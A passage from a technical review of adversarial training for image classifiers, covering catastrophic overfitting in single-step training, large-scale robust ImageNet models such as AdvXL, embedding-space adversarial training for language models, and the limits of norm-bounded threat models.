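$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the bound. A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The network had learned a loss surface so curved that the single step no longer led to a harmful image, although harmful images still existed elsewhere in the ball. Wong and colleagues found that PGD attacks on a collapsed network tend to end further inside the ball, at perturbation sizes that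 single-step training never produces.

A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

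Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every value of each PGD perturbation to the edge of its range, which removed that variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was unnecessary. Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For step size $\alpha$ and $d$ pixel values, the typical $\ell_2$ length is

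$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 8 levels and $\alpha$ at 10, the root-mean-square $\ell_2$ length of the random-start FGSM perturbation is about $7.1\sqrt d$, compared with $8\sqrt d$ for plain FGSM. With $\alpha$ at 16, it rises to $8\sqrt d$, and Wong and colleagues' training collapsed at that step size. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts.

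Random starts therefore only postpone the collapse. On CIFAR-10, they raised the largest bound at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer runs, random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, but at larger bounds.

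Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy dropped. This rescued plain FGSM at 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training ended so early.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. The network recovers, sometimes several times in one run.
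- *Make Some Noise* (2022) treats the random noise as data augmentation, so the noise can be larger than $\epsilon$.
- Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse at bounds up to 32/255 and in runs of 200 epochs.

Training with GradAlign is about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because GradAlign differentiates a gradient. This makes it roughly as slow as five-step PGD, so it loses much of FGSM's speed advantage.

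Two papers from 2026 explain how the collapse can escape notice. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. The jump to 86.7% accuracy on attacked images fits this account, since the attack uses the correct label and can leave a trace of it in the image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to parameters drifting in a direction that does not affect the training loss. In its example, PGD accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch while the training log looked normal. Single-step training therefore needs regular checks with a multi-step attack.

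Training on ImageNet seems less prone to collapse at the usual bounds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. However, they lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

### Attacking only selected examples

Another way to save computation is to run a strong attack on fewer images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch with ten-step PGD. They choose images with probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. In a batch of four images with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, a single draw would pick them with probabilities of about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The training loss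 combines the attacked images with the clean versions of the whole batch.

They compared this with attacking a random quarter, and with a rule that favours images whose parameter gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD:

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 11.6% |
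| Random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |

The ten-point advantage over random selection suggests that images near the decision boundary are the most useful to attack. Ghosh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about choosing unlabeled images.

The evidence that selection can replace full adversarial training is weaker. The network with full adversarial training reached only 38.0%, whereas Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 50.7% with seven-step PGD. Ordinary networks normally score about 0% at this bound, so the 11.6% in the first row suggests that the test attack was too weak. The paper's tables contain no AutoAttack results.

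The time saved was also less than expected. Attacking a quarter of the images should cut the gradient computations per image from 11 to about 4, but measured training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. Ye and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a nearly twofold reduction.

### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The standard $\ell_\infty$ bound for ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 bound. By 2023, the best results came from modern architectures trained on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers with a *convolutional stem*, which replaces the usual first step of cutting the image into patches with a few convolutional layers. Liu and colleagues (2023) did slightly better with a large Swin transformer, which restricts each layer's attention to small windows of the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*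 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised the record by more than eleven points with a method called AdvXL.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-2, 2020 | 69 million | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S, Singh and colleagues | 50 million | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | 198 million | 78.2% | 59.4% |
| Swin-L, Liu and colleagues | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
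| ConvNeXt-B, Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 89 million | 76.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first two rows are less precise than the rest because they come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested older RobustBench models on 1,000 images. Even so, a network from 2023 was far more robust than a larger one from 2020. In the same tests, accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so the ImageNet results for free and single-step training, which used only PGD, are probably too high by a similar amount.

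The figure for Huang and colleagues includes both generated images and their alignment method, which added two points.

The 30 robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* have robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. Their clean accuracy is 8.5 to 20 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

### AdvXL

AdvXL trains vision transformers in two stages. By default, the long first stage uses a weak, one-step attack on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. Shrinking the images cuts the computation per pass to about a quarter. The short second stage uses full-size images and three attack steps.

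Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, a transformer of about 87 million parameters. They measured robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack:

- Using small images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy by two points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of a full-size image needed the same computation but did worse, at 46.5% with random patches hidden and 49.3% with one block left visible.
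- Taking three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%.
- Taking one step instead of three in the second stage lowered it to 50.6%.
- Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

A network can therefore learn most of what it needs from weak attacks on small images, as long as it finishes with stronger attacks on full-size ones.

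The saving let Wang, Li and colleagues train on web collections of images with captions: LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion. These images have no class labels, so the caption takes the label's place. The text half of a CLIP-style model, which stays fixed during training, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image. For image $i$ in a batch, the probability of choosing the right caption is

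$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the probability reacts to differences. The loss also includes the reverse task of choosing the right image for each caption. Suppose $\tau=0.05$ and an image has similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three captions, the first of which is correct. The probability is then about 87%. An attack that swaps the first two similarities lowers it to 12%, and training teaches the network to resist such changes.

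In the next table, ImageNet-21K is a larger labeled dataset of 13 million images. Computation is in units of $10^{19}$ operations, as Wang, Li and colleagues count them.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
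| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Adding the more varied images of ImageNet-21K raised the ViT-L/16's robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of samples seen in training. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. This matches the CIFAR-10 results, where a shortage of images limited large networks. In the last two rows, the network, the images and the length of training all change at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

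Architecture mattered less than scale. A ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than the ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, but with LAION-400M, the ViT-L/16 was 3.7 points more robust than the ConvNeXt-L.

For their record, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-g/14 on 5.12 billion samples at only 84 by 84 pixels with two attack steps. They then used 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Although training used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the network also became much more robust under other norms:

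| Attack | Bound | Previous best | ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 2 | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| $\ell_1$ | 75 | 33.8% | 46.7% |

The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 pixels, had the previous best figures for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$. At 224 pixels, the same network reaches only 47.0% and 22.2%, so input size matters a great deal under these norms. The ViT-g/14 finished training at a similar size, 336 pixels, so larger inputs probably explain little of its lead.

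The record run took $6.3\times10^{20}$ operations, about 12 times as many as the previous best network. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more computation. Their totals appear to count only one forward pass per gradient computation and to treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Using the same counting method as the CIFAR-10 compute formula, the run took roughly $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record.

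### More data without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the average attack success rate by 3.2 points, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When the study separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 12.5. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the separate effect of data adds up to about two points.

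Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images were almost as robust.

These trends do not carry over to robustness within a norm ball, because the attacks do not limit the size of the change or search for the worst one. As in the linear example, a model can tolerate random changes and still fail in the worst case.

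The models also had no adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks, except in the study's separate experiments with masks. Without such training, Shafahi and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly but only 0.04% under a 100-step PGD attack at 2/255. More data can improve such a network's accuracy on rotated or recoloured images while its worst-case accuracy stays near zero. AdvXL is better evidence on norm-bounded attacks because it trains on them. The 2025 study leaves gradient-based attacks to future work.

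### Language models

Adversarial training is slow for language models because text consists of separate tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts the way they can change pixels. Finding a harmful prompt therefore requires a search over possible replacements. But a language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied norm-bounded perturbations to these embeddings and found them with gradients, much as PGD does for images. Models trained this way also resisted attacks that change the text itself. However, the perturbed embeddings usually match no real text, so robustness to them does not guarantee robustness to every prompt.

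Larger language models are not consistently more robust, according to work by Howe and colleagues cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender, but larger models gain more from defensive training. The more recent *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* is consistent with this benefit of size, since the adversarial training its models needed grew more slowly than their size. The computation for ordinary training grows faster than model size if developers enlarge the training text in proportion, so adversarial training should take a smaller share of computation as models grow.

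## Where the norm bound itself sets the limit

Robust accuracy is a sensible measure only if every image in the norm ball still shows its original class. Norms measure how much the pixels change but not what the change depicts, so some perturbed images no longer match their original label. The ball also leaves out most of the ways a real attacker could alter a picture.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

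*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A classifier is too sensitive if a small perturbation changes its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing. It is too invariant if a small perturbation changes what people see in the picture but the classifier's answer stays the same. Adversarial training addresses only excessive sensitivity.

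Resisting imperceptible changes can conflict with detecting meaningful ones because norms do not rank changes as people do. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A network whose output stays the same under every change of this size will classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while a network trained with a smaller bound may misclassify the noisy image. A better distance measure would avoid this conflict, but they proved that building a perfect one is as hard as classification itself, because copying the label of the nearest example would then always give the right answer.

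On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.4 lets an attacker dim white strokes to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4. In one study, a researcher edited 50 test digits by hand within this bound, and 40 people labeled the edited digits along with other images. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original. An automated method, which moved each image towards the closest training image of another class, succeeded on 37%.

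One published network had a certified accuracy of 87% at this bound. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated images and only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same throughout a ball in which the right answer changes. If 87% of images have a certificate and 88% can be turned into another digit within the bound, at least 75% meet both conditions, and the network must be wrong somewhere in each of those balls.

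A network can be too invariant without scoring lower on the benchmark. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large norm bounds still did worse than an undefended network on images whose digit had changed.

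The MNIST bound of 0.4 allows each pixel to change by up to 102 of 255 levels. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cited work in which perturbations of 25 levels reliably fooled people, so the standard bound of 8 still looked fairly safe.

### Invalid images on CIFAR-10

Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues found that 8 levels can be enough. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then classified the originals. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence.

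The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The rest showed no clear object.

The next table gives the arithmetic behind the study's main figures. The people recognised an average of 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would recognise the other 7,371 correctly.

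| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| People, average | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46% | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images explain some of the network's shortfall from 100%, but almost none of the gap between it and people. Most of the network's errors, 1,902 of 2,629, were on valid images.

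The 79.49% figure is also biased in this network's favor, because every image removed was one it had misclassified, and removing those could only raise its score. Attacks on another network would produce different invalid images, so a fair ranking would need to exclude the same images for every network.

The human estimate is rough. All three participants belonged to the research team, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was small. The participants also made mistakes on the original images, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones. This implies that 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of human error come from images that were hard to classify even before the attack.

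Human accuracy within the norm ball is probably below 90%. If people misclassified just 2% of the 7,371 images they weren't shown, the estimate would fall to 89.0%. More importantly, the attack searched for perturbations that fool the network, and searching for ones that fool people could turn up many more.

### Comparison with the predicted plateau

The human estimate is within one percentage point of the 89.8% plateau that the main scaling law predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues took this as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau. The close match is partly luck, since their more complicated formula predicts a plateau of 86.8%, and the human figure depends on the assumptions above. The match makes such a limit plausible but does not establish that invalid images cause the plateau.

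Invalid images do not strictly cap the benchmark score either. The benchmark compares each answer with the original label, so a network could exceed 90% by keeping that label after the picture has changed, as the certified MNIST network did. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between classes suggest this is possible on CIFAR-10, because balls of radius 8 levels around images from different classes should not overlap. A perfect score would then require giving answers that people consider wrong for the invalid images.

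Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used several versions of ResNet-50 to perturb ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained.

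With an $\ell_2$ bound of 30, perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The perturbations disrupted people's answers about equally often at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

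This bound is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per colour value. It is also far larger than the standard ImageNet bound of 4/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ norm of at most about 6. Targeted perturbations began to have a clear effect on people at a norm of about 9, so the experiment does not show that the ImageNet benchmark contains invalid images. It does suggest that fooling a robust network requires changing features that people also use. If so, a growing share of the remaining errors could be on invalid images as networks improve.

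Robust networks still do not classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because every choice matched exactly one network in the pair.

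Better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This gap is consistent with the mismatch between networks' classes and human classes that Salvatore and colleagues measured using dimension.

### Attacks outside the ball

A real attacker has no reason to stay inside the norm ball. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models under conditions that their training had not covered. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, they used six unseen attacks:

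- an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a larger bound of 12/255
- an $\ell_2$ attack with a bound of 0.5
- an attack that shifts colours
- an attack that moves pixels slightly
- two attacks limited by a learned measure of visual similarity

They also ran the standard attack on changed test images, such as blurred or foggy versions and pictures from other collections.

| Network | Standard attack | Unseen attacks, average | Standard attack, changed images |
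|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 35.8% | 44.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WRN-70-16 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 42.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 59.8% | 31.1% | 36.7% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 52.6% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Single-step training, ResNet-18 | 43.3% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

Wang and colleagues' network is 18 points more robust than the TRADES network under the standard attack but only 9 points more robust under the unseen ones, so about half of the progress carried over. The unseen-attack score averages over very different attacks, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that robustness to norm-bounded attacks poorly predicted robustness to the others. One network outside this table had only 53.8% robust accuracy under the standard attack but 46.2% under the unseen attacks, well above the score of the record holder of the time.

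Training with a larger bound can make the problem worse. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack relative to that of networks trained against that attack, with 100 meaning equal accuracy. The unseen attacks were an $\ell_1$ attack, warping, changes to JPEG compression, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise.

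| $\ell_\infty$ training bound, in levels | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | $\ell_2$ score | Unseen attacks, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Moderate $\ell_\infty$ training tripled the score on unseen attacks. Beyond 8 levels, the networks lost robustness to everything except $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark.

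Defended models do much worse against the attack they resist least well than they do on average. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each model relative to networks trained against each attack, which allows for attacks so strong that no model could resist them. The best average score was 67.8, but the best worst-case score was 3.3. Every model did worse than random guessing on at least one attack.

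When Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to training, the average score rose significantly but the worst-case score hardly changed. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that extra data and larger models rarely raised robustness under new conditions above what the standard score predicts. More images mainly improve robustness to the attacks used in training and to similar ones.

### The case for norm bounds

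Researchers use norm bounds because the broadest definition of an adversarial example is hard to test. It covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model answer wrongly, so a person has to judge every image. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a study of why attacks work, used an artificial task in which a formula gave the true class, so it could exclude attacks that changed that class. For real images, it had to assume that attacks left the true class unchanged.

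A norm ball replaces that judgement with an exact rule. Anyone can check whether a perturbation is inside it, and PGD can easily project back onto it. Croce and colleagues can also rank models on one standardised test because the rule is the same for all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm ball a model of the attacker, "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

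On this view, robustness within the norm ball is a minimum requirement. If a person still recognises a perturbed image and a network does not, the network has failed, whatever other attacks exist. The record network failed in this way on 1,902 valid images, 19% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the benchmark can still measure substantial progress.

### A direction-based alternative

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure that takes account of a perturbation's direction as well as its size. For an image $x$, they call a direction $u$ unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true class. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

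$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where the first maximum is over all unsafe directions, $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the distance that $\delta$ moves the image along $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance at which the class changes. Suppose there is one unsafe direction and the class changes after 10 units. A perturbation of length 5 in that direction has a threat of 0.5, and one of the same length at right angles to it has a threat of 0.

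Nobody knows the true class boundaries, so in practice the method takes its unsafe directions from training images of other classes. On ImageNet, it gave low threat values to noise, blur and compression, even when their norms were large, and high values to changes that altered the class. Attacks can project onto the permitted set, and Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to it. Networks trained to imitate human judgements of similarity can also define the set, but attackers can fool those networks too.

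The direction-based measure might not exclude the invalid images on CIFAR-10. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, a test image perturbed by 8 levels is still at least 48 levels from the nearest training image of another class, even if people now see a dog instead of a horse.
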